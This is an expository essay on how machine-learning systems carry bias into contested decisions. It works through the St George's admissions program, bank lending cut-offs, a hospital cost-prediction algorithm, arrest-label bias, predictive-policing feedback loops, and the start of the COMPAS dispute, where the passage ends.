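# How machine learning carries bias into decisions where values are disputed

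## What a learned system is and when its values are disputed

Algorithmic bias usually means systematic differences in how computer systems treat groups of people, especially those that people think unfair. It concerns philosophers and lawyers as well as computer scientists, because banks, employers, courts, hospitals and welfare offices now use learned systems. A learned system is software whose behaviour engineers fit to examples instead of writing it out as rules. The worry is older than the present technology. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Joseph Weizenbaum, who built an early banking computer for the Bank of America in the 1950s, argued that computers let large institutions entrench their existing hierarchies.

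### The St George's program

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, set out to automate the initial screening of applications. The school rejected three-quarters of applicants at that stage, based on the written form alone, and about 70% of those interviewed received an offer. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes how Franglen studied the way he and his colleagues chose applicants, then wrote a program to mimic them. He wanted to save time and hoped to make the choices more consistent. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the human assessors, and the two agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

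The program inferred race, which the application form did not ask about, from surname and place of birth, and marked applicants down for it. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reprints, reported that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. In November 1986, Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, came across an administrator using the program and asked him to enter the same candidate twice, once as a white man and once as a non-white woman. Collier (2020) recalls in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* that the candidate scored 19 as a man, which would have earned an interview, and 37 as a woman, which would not, since a high score counted against an applicant. The 18-point gap matches the penalties that IEEE Spectrum takes from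 the official inquiry, 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for being a woman, though the magazine describes them as deductions from a score where high was good.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination in a report of 25 February 1988. Four days later, the government told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988).

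The program's makers checked it against the selectors' decisions, and it copied them well, so a test of accuracy could never have exposed the fault. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program added no new bias. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools: 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster. A later national study, *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to win a place even after the researchers allowed for qualifications and some other predictors, and having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. Selectors across the country seem to have used much the same cue that Franglen had put into code, though the code made the practice easier to prove.

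### From examples to decisions

Franglen wrote his rules by hand and adjusted them until they matched past gradings. A modern learned system makes the adjustments automatically, and it does not have to copy human judgments. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning (2023), distinguishes three kinds of software: software that applies rules officials have already written, software that reproduces past human judgments, as at St George's, and software that predicts an outcome so that an institution can act on the prediction. Lending is the standard example of the third kind.

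Suppose a bank holds records of 10,000 past loans. Each record, called an example, lists facts about the borrower, such as income, debts and years in the same job, and carries a label, "repaid" or "not repaid". Repayment is the target, the outcome the bank wants to predict. A learning procedure gives the facts provisional weights, compares the resulting predictions with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. It repeats this until further adjustments bring little improvement. The resulting formula is the model. It gives each new applicant a score, and a score of 0.85 means that about 85 in 100 people with that score should repay. *Algorithmic Fairness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that such a score can be accurate about the group even if this applicant does not repay.

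A bank that scores loan applicants must also choose a cut-off for lending. If a repaid loan earns £100 and an unpaid one loses £900, lending to someone whose chance of repaying is *p* brings in 100*p* − 900(1 − *p*) pounds on average, which is above zero only when *p* is above 0.9. The bank therefore refuses an applicant at 0.85, who would very probably have repaid. If a public lender uses the same model but counts every refusal of a good borrower as a harm worth £200, its average gain from lending rather than refusing is 300*p* − 900(1 − *p*) pounds, so its cut-off drops to 0.75 and the same applicant gets the loan. Past records can't settle which cut-off is right, because the lenders differ only in how they value refusing a good borrower.

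The other ingredients involve choices too. A recorded fact may be a proxy, standing in for something else, as surname and birthplace did for race at St George's. A label may differ from the truth it is supposed to record. An employer who wants to predict who will be a "good employee" may have only managers' performance reviews, and then the system learns to predict managers' opinions. Barocas and colleagues think many systems that seem to predict an objective outcome are replicating human judgment.

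A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text instead of a score with a cut-off. It learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast amount of writing, so the labels come from the text itself. In post-training, developers adjust it using human or written judgments about which answers are good. Those judgments play roughly the role that repayment plays for the bank, but people disagree far more about which answers are good than about whether a loan was repaid.

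### Two meanings of "bias"

Almost nobody would now defend what the program at St George's did. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophical paper on what accusations of bias require of people, describes a harder case. A bank's system grants fewer loans to members of an ethnic minority. The difference disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority do worse on those measures because they have faced discrimination in schooling, housing and work, and as a result they are less likely to repay. The system predicts accurately, and its use widens the wealth gap between the groups.

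Both sides of an argument about this bank can agree that approval rates differ. Descriptive bias is a measurable difference like this one in how a system treats different groups or performs for them, with no judgment that the difference is wrong. Objectionable bias is descriptive bias that is also morally wrong, and most people who accuse a system of bias mean this kind. Barocas and colleagues' *Introduction* illustrates the distinction with Amazon's free same-day delivery. A 2016 investigation found that in many US cities white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered it. If Amazon had instead favoured postal codes ending in an odd digit, the difference in treatment would have been just as systematic, but there would have been no similar outcry.

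*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* defines descriptive bias more narrowly, as a difference in predictive accuracy between groups. By that definition, the bank's system might not be biased even descriptively, since it may predict repayment equally well for each group. But people argue about the lending gap, so it seems better to count differences in treatment as well.

Writers disagree about how to handle the ambiguity of the word "bias". *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (2023) argues that the confusion has held up work on clear cases of discrimination. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, mostly keep the neutral sense, a systematic deviation from some standard, and ask people to name the standard. A model of student success that matches past records has no statistical bias in their sense, but it may still be morally biased if it depends on a student's gender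 in an illegitimate way. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* opposes the neutral usage because listeners will still hear the blame the word carries in ordinary speech, and removing that blame could weaken a valuable norm against discrimination. That concern is fair when "bias" is used alone, but much weaker when the speaker specifies "statistical" or "moral" bias.

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had objectionable bias in mind in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), where they divided it by origin. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, give a clear summary:

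- **Pre-existing bias** has its roots in institutions, practices and attitudes that usually existed before the system did. St George's is a plain instance.
- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the tools, from forcing a vague human quality into numbers, or from using a procedure outside the setting it suits.
- **Emergent bias** appears in use, some time after the design is complete, because social knowledge or values have changed or because the actual users differ from the ones the designers imagined.

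In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) finds this division too coarse. Her test case is Street Bump, a phone app that detected potholes from the jolts of a car and reported them to the city of Boston. Wealthier districts had more smartphones, so they sent in more reports. Stinson sees no way to choose whether to blame the existing inequality in phone ownership, the app's dependence on a certain kind of phone, or the mismatch between expected and actual users. She proposes asking separately where in the system the bias is and who, if anyone, is responsible for it.

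Her example shows that the categories overlap. They can still be useful, because each of the three descriptions of Street Bump identifies something that a city could have noticed and changed. Simon and colleagues relay a different complaint, that researchers working on fairness in machine learning have focused on pre-existing bias and neglected the other categories.

### Where values are disputed

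Lending is a disputed domain, an area of decision where people who agree on the facts still disagree about which outcome is right or fair. The bank's defenders and critics could have all the same records and predictions, and know the whole history of discrimination behind them, and still disagree about whether it should lend as it does. Binns, writing on the accountability of automated decisions, expects reasonable people to go on differing about the moral standing of such systems. A system that reads handwritten digits also learns from labelled examples, and it may well misread some people's writing more often than others', but there is a right answer to whether a scrawl is a 1 or a 7. The writer usually knows it, and everybody wants the system to find it.

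The dispute is more about the decision than the software. When a phone checks a face before unlocking, whether the owner is holding it is a matter of fact. Police who scan a crowd with similar software raise questions that facts about identity can't answer.

Fazelpour and Danks argue that disagreement about values causes more trouble in machine learning than in ordinary politics. In politics, people with different values can often back the same policy. In machine learning, different values almost always require different objective functions (the formula that defines success during learning), so they almost never lead to the same algorithm. This claim is stronger for the fitted models than for the decisions, because two different models can put most applicants on the same side of a cut-off, so that the choice of values matters for the applicants near it.

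People who disagree about a learned system may disagree about what its goal should be. Fazelpour and Danks take the case of a university that predicts "student success" from past students' records. Success could mean grades, salary after graduation, the prestige of the employer or the respect of fellow students. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a system trained on first-year grades will rate minority applicants lower than one trained on second-year grades. Human committees can leave their goals vague. Barocas and colleagues cite research on American housing authorities, which put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens and rarely explained why. To use a learned system, they would have had to specify a target. But an institution with several goals then has to combine them into one number, and few people get to debate how.

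People who agree on the target may still disagree about how the benefits and errors should be distributed. The bank can refuse people who would have repaid or lend to people who will not, and moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. It also matters which groups bear the mistakes and how much the mistakes harm them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a system that wrongly rates a larger share of one group than of another as likely to reoffend. The first group has a serious complaint if a high rating leads to prison, but the complaint largely goes away if the same scores lead to an offer of helpful services.

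Other critics object to basing the decision on prediction at all. Younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, yet judges are reluctant to give them longer sentences for that reason because they consider young people less to blame, and a better forecast would not change their view. Similarly, equal error rates for every race would not satisfy someone who objects to the use of a face-analysis system for oppressive purposes. Barocas and colleagues hold that whether to use such a system at all should be settled first, and they warn that firms can fairly easily equalise decisions between groups without answering that question. They are right about the logical order, but many institutions already decide by prediction, and people who think they should stop still have an interest in how errors are distributed in the meantime.

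Five views on these disputes have serious defenders. One is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, so that 0.85 stands for the same chance of repayment in every group. A rival view is that wrongful refusals and false alarms should count equally whichever group they fall on. Others hold that acting on even an accurate prediction can be wrong when past injustice produced the facts behind it, since doing so may deepen the disadvantage. Defenders of public justification would let people with power over others impose only those standards of fairness that nobody could reasonably disagree with. Some critics oppose any use of prediction for certain decisions, even if the system is accurate and its errors fall evenly across groups.

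## How bias passes from data into decisions

People who hold any of these five views would want a bank to correct a mistyped income in someone's record. Much of what critics call algorithmic bias comes from faults nearly as plain as that one, but some comes from choices that one camp considers mistaken and another considers correct. The results can look much the same, so finding the cause requires looking at how people built the system, beginning with the choice of target.

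### The wrong target

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nurses and appointments. The programmes are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such system, a commercial product of a type that the industry applies to about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained the system's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely see together. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

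At the 97th percentile of the system's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The system's makers had left race out of the inputs and trained it to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year, which it did about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to have medical costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

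American health care spends about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost understates how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the spending gap, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, low trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

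The team then trained three new models that differed only in what they were trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of those in the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The chronic-condition model was modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

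The study's best-known figure is larger: without the bias, the Black share of patients put forward automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill, judging illness by what the hospital recorded afterwards. A real system would not have those later records when it made its predictions, so the retrained models are a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

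The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758. Doctors had corrected much less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with an expected 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

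Whether everyone should call this an error depends on the programme's purpose. Its stated goal was to find patients with complex needs, and cost was a bad stand-in for need. An insurer that openly wanted to save money could defend using cost, though Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes don't reduce costs overall, so avoidable cost would have been a better target even for that insurer. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the decisive fault was the mismatch between need and cost, not model bias in the conventional sense, and that the system would have passed an ordinary validity test. The point about the test seems right, because checking predicted costs against actual costs can't show that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

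### Skewed labels

Builders can choose the right target and still have poor records of it. American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to detain before trial. Judges want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record whom the police arrested. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel call this gap label bias in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023). They cite research from Seattle, where police concentrated in certain areas and, as a result, arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did the same.

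Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information can make a prediction worse when the labels are skewed. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and where people live has little effect on whether they offend. Heavier policing means that fewer offences lead to the same record, so the person in that neighbourhood has probably offended less and will probably offend less in future. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. If a model is trained on arrests, adding neighbourhood as an input will therefore raise that person's score when it should lower it.

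Suppose a model uses facts *X* to predict a true outcome *Y*, but is trained on a recorded stand-in, *Y′*. Its builders might add another fact, *Z*, and the model's predictions would change linearly with *Z*. If, among people with the same *X*, *Z* is positively correlated with *Y′* but negatively correlated with *Y*, or the reverse, then the model predicts *Y* at least as well without *Z* as with it, measured by average squared error. When *Y′* differs from *Y* only by random noise, more information generally helps.

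A model's builders can calculate from their data how an input correlates with arrests, but not how it correlates with crime, because nobody observes all the crimes. In a test on 25,918 felony cases from one American county, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore had to simulate the offending, and the value of adding location as an input depended on how strongly they assumed neighbourhood affects crime. So the choice of inputs rests partly on a theory of how police operate.

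Arrest labels may understate a group's offending as well as overstate it. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. Most of the difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. Police may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or residents with a history of mistreatment by police may be less willing to cooperate. A system trained on these arrests could understate the risk that some offenders pose, and many of the people it failed to protect would be Black.

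Skewed labels also distort checks on finished systems. To see whether a risk score treats races alike, researchers often compare people with the same criminal history. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) examines what happens when researchers use arrests in place of that history. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, people with matching arrest records have not behaved the same way, and a score that treats them equally may still be unfair.

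Almost everyone would call a skewed label an error, because a prosecutor and a civil-rights lawyer both want a crime forecast to predict crime. They may disagree strongly about the size and direction of the skew, but that disagreement is about facts, even if the facts are hard to get.

### Missing outcomes

Some labels don't exist. For example, a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) note in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that, similarly, employers see the work only of people they hired, and courts learn about reoffending only from prisoners they release.

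The bank described earlier lends when the chance of repayment is above 0.9. Suppose that two groups of applicants both repay 92% of the time, and that the bank has made 20 loans to each. By luck, 19 of 20 borrowers repaid in one group and 17 of 20 in the other, so the bank estimates their chances at 0.95 and 0.85. It keeps lending to the first group, and its estimate settles towards 0.92 as results come in, but it stops lending to the second and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. A group that repays 92% of the time will have luck this bad, with 17 or fewer repayments in 20 loans, about one time in five.

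Missing outcomes can also make a group look too good. If loan officers accepted only the few applicants from a group who impressed them in person, the records may show that the group nearly always repays. A bank using a model trained on those records, without any record of the good impression, will then lend too freely to the rest of the group. The bank can learn of this mistake from unpaid loans. Underestimating a group is harder to detect because rejected applicants have no chance to show they would have repaid, so the mistake lasts longer. It most often affects groups to whom the bank has lent little, whose estimates rest on few cases.

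This is an error by everyone's standards, including the bank's. The bank gains £100 on a repaid loan and loses £900 on an unpaid one, so each refusal in the unlucky group costs it £20 on average. The obvious remedy is to lend to some applicants whom the model would refuse and see whether they repay. People can reasonably disagree about who should pay for that experiment, and few would want to run a similar one by releasing prisoners whom a model rates as dangerous.

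### Too few examples of a group

A learning procedure that minimises total errors can leave a high error rate on a small group. Suppose 95% of the faces in a set of photographs belong to one group and 5% to another. A model that gets 1% of the large group and 30% of the small group wrong has an overall error rate of 2.45%. A model that gets 3% of each group wrong has a higher overall error rate, so the procedure would select the first model.

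*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. They misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The companies responded quickly, and *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points in a second test. For the separate task of matching a face to an identity, the US standards agency NIST reported in 2019 that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference, so the gap was not inevitable.

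The same problem occurs outside face recognition. Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, describes object-recognition systems that did poorly at recognizing household items in poorer countries because most of their training pictures came from richer ones. Soap, for instance, looks different in different parts of the world. Similarly, a voice-recognition system trained mainly on audiobooks may recognize standard speech well but regional accents poorly.

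Gathering better examples can lead to lawsuits, as it did for IBM. In 2018 the company released a set of faces selected for diversity, taken from Flickr photographs whose licences allowed reuse. People sued IBM under an Illinois privacy law for processing their biometric data without consent, and also sued Microsoft and Google for using the set. IBM withdrew the set. Xiang notes that other large collections of Flickr pictures, put together with less thought for fairness, remained available and drew no lawsuits.

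People who accept a system's purpose agree that worse performance on a neglected group is a fault. But someone who objects to police face recognition altogether may not welcome a version that identifies everyone equally well.

### Removing race or sex from the data

Many developers respond to worries about discrimination by deleting race and sex from the inputs. PredPol, a company that sold software for predicting where crime would occur, said that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" that rival products faced, according to The Markup (2021). The hospital system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied also left out race. Yet Black and white patients with the same score went on to have almost the same medical costs, so the other inputs already contained nearly all the information about cost that race would have added.

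Several traits that each weakly indicate membership of a group can together indicate it strongly. Suppose a fifth of applicants belong to a minority, so the odds that a given applicant belongs to it are 1 to 4. Suppose also that five recorded traits, such as postcode, type of school and choice of shops, are each twice as common in the minority as among everyone else. If the traits are independent within each group, an applicant who has all five has odds of 32 to 4, which is a probability of about 89%. Real traits overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but real systems also use far more than five traits.

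Gabbrielle Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias: On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology* (2021) explains how a program can make biased decisions without anyone writing a prejudiced rule. Her example uses nearest neighbours, one of the simplest learning methods. The program plots past cases by their recorded traits, finds the five closest to a new case, and gives the new case the label most of them have. It can sort skis from snowboards by length and width. Given people's ages and the labels "good with computers" and "bad with computers", it will classify most old people as bad with computers, although its code only calculates distance. If the programmer replaces age with how much each person trusts Fox News, whose median viewer is 65, the results will be much the same.

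Johnson thinks human bias can work in this way too. She imagines three people who each rush to help an elderly colleague, Jan, join a video call. One believes that old people are bad with computers. Another sincerely denies believing it and can't explain why she offered to help. The third has never thought about Jan's age but knows that Jan trusts Fox News. All three treat Jan alike, but only the first holds the stereotype as a belief. Johnson offers this as a plausible account of the mind, so it is more speculative than her claim about software, which doesn't depend on it.

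She concludes that designers face a dilemma she calls the Proxy Problem. Leaving correlated traits in brings back the old pattern, but taking them out makes the system less accurate. A philosophy department might hide applicants' names and judge them by their publications, but women write about 14 to 16% of the papers in philosophy journals while making up about 25% of the faculty. If it ignored publications, the department would lose an obvious measure of academic success.

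The dilemma is real when the labels are right, but it can disappear when they are skewed. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that in that case, dropping a trait such as neighbourhood sometimes improves predictions of what people actually do. Johnson partly anticipates this when she says that an unjust society has shaped the standards by which people judge accuracy.

Deleting race from the data does not guarantee that race has no effect on decisions, and whether any remaining effect is wrong is a separate question. Using postcode is clearly a mistake if it improves the forecast only because police watch some postcodes more closely. But people disagree about using it when it helps predict who will repay a loan, and about when a trait correlated with race counts morally as a stand-in for race.

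### When a model exaggerates a pattern

In the cases so far, the model reproduces a pattern in its data, but a model can also make the pattern stronger. Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a system to describe what people in photographs were doing. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training pictures, but the system described 84% of the cooks in new pictures as women.

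If two-thirds of the cooks in a set of kitchen photographs are women, but nobody can tell from the pictures which ones, a program that always answers "woman" is right 67% of the time. A program that answers "woman" for a random two-thirds of the pictures and "man" for the rest is right only 56% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore favours the first program, which exaggerates the two-to-one ratio in the data by labelling every cook a woman. Xiang notes that widely used image collections show women cooking far more often than men, so the conditions for this effect are common.

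Cut-offs can also exaggerate small differences between groups in lending. Suppose a bank knows nothing about its applicants except their group, and one group repays 91% of the time and the other 89%. If the bank requires at least a 90% chance of repayment, it lends to everybody in the first group and nobody in the second. Better information about individuals would shrink that gap, so exaggeration tends to be worst where a system has the least information.

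*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that a standard model amplified the racial bias in its criminal-justice data by 10.66 percentage points, or about a fifth. This increase is much smaller than in the extreme cases above but still substantial, especially because the data already reflected a history of biased enforcement.

Someone who wants an accurate picture of who cooks will regard the 84% as an error, while someone who wants the most correct captions may accept it. The bank's position is easier to defend given its aims, because it makes money on one group and would lose money on the other. Critics of that result have to object to the cut-off or to the lack of information about individuals.

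### Feedback

A system in use also affects the data its owners later use to retrain it. The best-studied case is predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crimes to suggest where officers should patrol. Ensign and colleagues modelled it with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A and each black ball for one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, he or she adds another ball of that colour. In the simplest version, crime is equally common in both districts and the officer records it honestly.

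The urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first recorded crime is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the officer goes to A on two days out of three. Because crime is equally common in both districts, there is a two-in-three chance that the next recorded crime will also be in A. If it is, the chance rises to three in four. Each crime recorded in A sends more patrols there, and those patrols record more crime.

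The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but usually not at one half. Ensign and colleagues show that the final proportion is a random draw from a beta distribution, a standard curve over the values between 0 and 1, whose shape here depends only on the starting number of balls of each colour. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so half the time one district ends up with more than three times as many patrols as the other. With a longer history, the final split stays close to the initial imbalance. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black, the final share for A averages 60% and will almost always lie between 50% and 70%. Even years of honest recording do not move that average towards the correct figure of 50%.

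When crime rates differ, the model does eventually send every patrol to the area with the higher rate, but this can take a very long time. If a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, its average course takes about 30,000 recorded crimes to reach even a two-to-one split. At one visit a day, that is nearly 800 years.

Patrol allocations can shift much faster when a system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues gave every ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each day and used estimates of drug crime in the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model came to send all patrols to the district with more estimated crime, although its share of crime justified only 56.7% of them. Discarding records can also concentrate patrols in one district when crime is equal,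 because once the last ball of one colour is gone, the officer never returns to the district it represents. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a simulation by the European Union's rights agency in which crime was uniform, yet after 40 weeks a machine learning system was sending every patrol to one district.

Calls from the public weaken the loop, because residents can report crimes where no officer is present. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, and both match the true level of crime, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, close to the correct share. In their simulations of PredPol's method, however, the loop seemed to persist even with many reports.

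Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If officers spend 90% of their time in one district and 10% in another, the department should discard 90% of the crimes they discover in the first district and 10% of those they discover in the second before retraining the system. In simulation, this brought patrols back to roughly the right proportions. But the method assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate in both districts, and the researchers warn that it might fail if they don't.

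The Oakland data come from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who ran PredPol's published method on the city's drug-crime records. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, reports that the software would have sent police almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods with large minority populations, although health surveys suggested that drug use was spread across the city. According to the American Mathematical Society, Black residents were about twice as likely as white residents to be targeted, although the two groups had similar estimated rates of drug use.

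Critics replied that PredPol uses crime reports instead of arrests, that it doesn't predict drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum answers that the Oakland records did include reports that led to no arrest, and that drug crime was useful because health surveys offer an independent check. She adds that finding extra crime in targeted areas would skew the data even if they were representative at first. Her answer on the mechanism is convincing, but burglary victims usually call the police, so a system trained on burglary reports should have a much weaker feedback loop than one trained on drug arrests.

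Field evidence is scarcer. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial that aimed to reduce burglary and car theft in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas, chosen at random from two versions, one by an algorithm that used reported crimes and one by a human analyst. Each racial or ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's target areas had roughly twice as many arrests as the analyst's, but also roughly twice as much crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

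Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol. A bigger problem is that the trial compared the software with analysts who might have had biases of their own. The two methods also alternated by day within the same divisions, so any change that patrols made to later records would have affected both methods. The trial is decent evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more skewed, but it could hardly have detected a feedback loop.

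*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared three systems using crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew over time in most scenarios, but not when the pattern of reported crime shifted enough to move police attention to other neighbourhoods. The models also responded differently to the same feedback loop. Runaway feedback looks like a common risk whose size depends on the data and the model.

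Language models can enter a similar loop when developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. Suppose a turn of phrase from a minority dialect appears in 1% of sentences. A random sample of 100 sentences will miss it 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that rare material disappears first over successive generations of models. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot found in *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024) that minority groups lose representation this way even when the original data are unbiased. The remedy is fairly simple in principle. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the collapse does not occur if developers keep the original human data and add the new text to it.

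Ensign and colleagues make the debatable assumption that a district's share of the police should match its share of the crime. A city might instead prefer to send officers where they prevent the most harm, or to limit how often any neighbourhood has to put up with them. But a loop that lets chance decide where police go serves none of these aims, because they all require knowing where crime happens, and the loop hides that.

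### Accurate records of an unjust world

A bank could choose the right target, record it correctly, lend to some risky applicants to see whether they repay, and sample every group well. Its system could then be accurate and still widen a gap that past discrimination created, as with the bank described earlier.

Johnson distinguishes errors in collecting or labelling data from bias that remains when the data are accurate. Her chart of age and computer skills could mislead because the programmer collected the data at a library on the day teenagers were teaching care home residents to use social media, or because the person who labelled the cases was prejudiced. But if older people really are worse with computers on average, perhaps because society has given them fewer chances to learn, careful random sampling would produce the same chart. She doubts that unproblematic data exist for many social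 decisions. Xiang compares a globally representative dataset to an undistorted mirror, whose reflection may still be unflattering.

Johnson compares such a system to a robot that assumes light comes from above. The assumption works because light usually does come from above, and it would fail in a place where it didn't. Similarly, a system trained to predict life in a society shaped by discrimination will keep relying on the patterns that discrimination produced until the society changes.

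Only some people would call this an error. The bank has done nothing wrong in the view of someone who asks only that scores mean the same for every group, but people who object to building on past injustice would object even more if the records were more accurate. The hospital could replace cost with illness because it had wanted to measure illness. The bank has no similar fix, because it wants to predict repayment and its system already does that well.

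## The COMPAS dispute and why fairness measures conflict

The bank's defenders can say that its system predicts equally well for every group, but "equally well" has several meanings. A 2016 dispute over a risk score in American courts showed this, and researchers soon proved that a single system can rarely satisfy all of those meanings.

The company Northpointe sold the score, called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which the defendant answers or officials fill in from criminal records. None asks about race, although one asks whether a parent ever went to jail. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

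The dispute began with *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica. One of its cases is that of Paul Zilly, who stole a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail and Zilly's lawyer agreed. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, threw out the deal and gave him two years in state prison. The judge later cut this to 18 months, the sentence he thought he would have given without COMPAS.

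### Two true claims about the same data

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that COMPAS gave such scores to 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest (45%) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest (23%). COMPAS gave low scores to 48% of the white defendants who were arrested again, compared with 28% of the Black ones.

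Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias, arguing that a given rating meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica's own counts largely support this, since 63% of the flagged Black defendants and 59% of the flagged white defendants were arrested again. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, found similar rearrest rates for Black and white defendants in each risk category. The three researchers said they were not advocating for COMPAS. Police rearrested 75% of high-risk Black defendants and 73% of high-risk white defendants. The figures were 56% and 53% for medium risk, and 35% and 29% for low risk.

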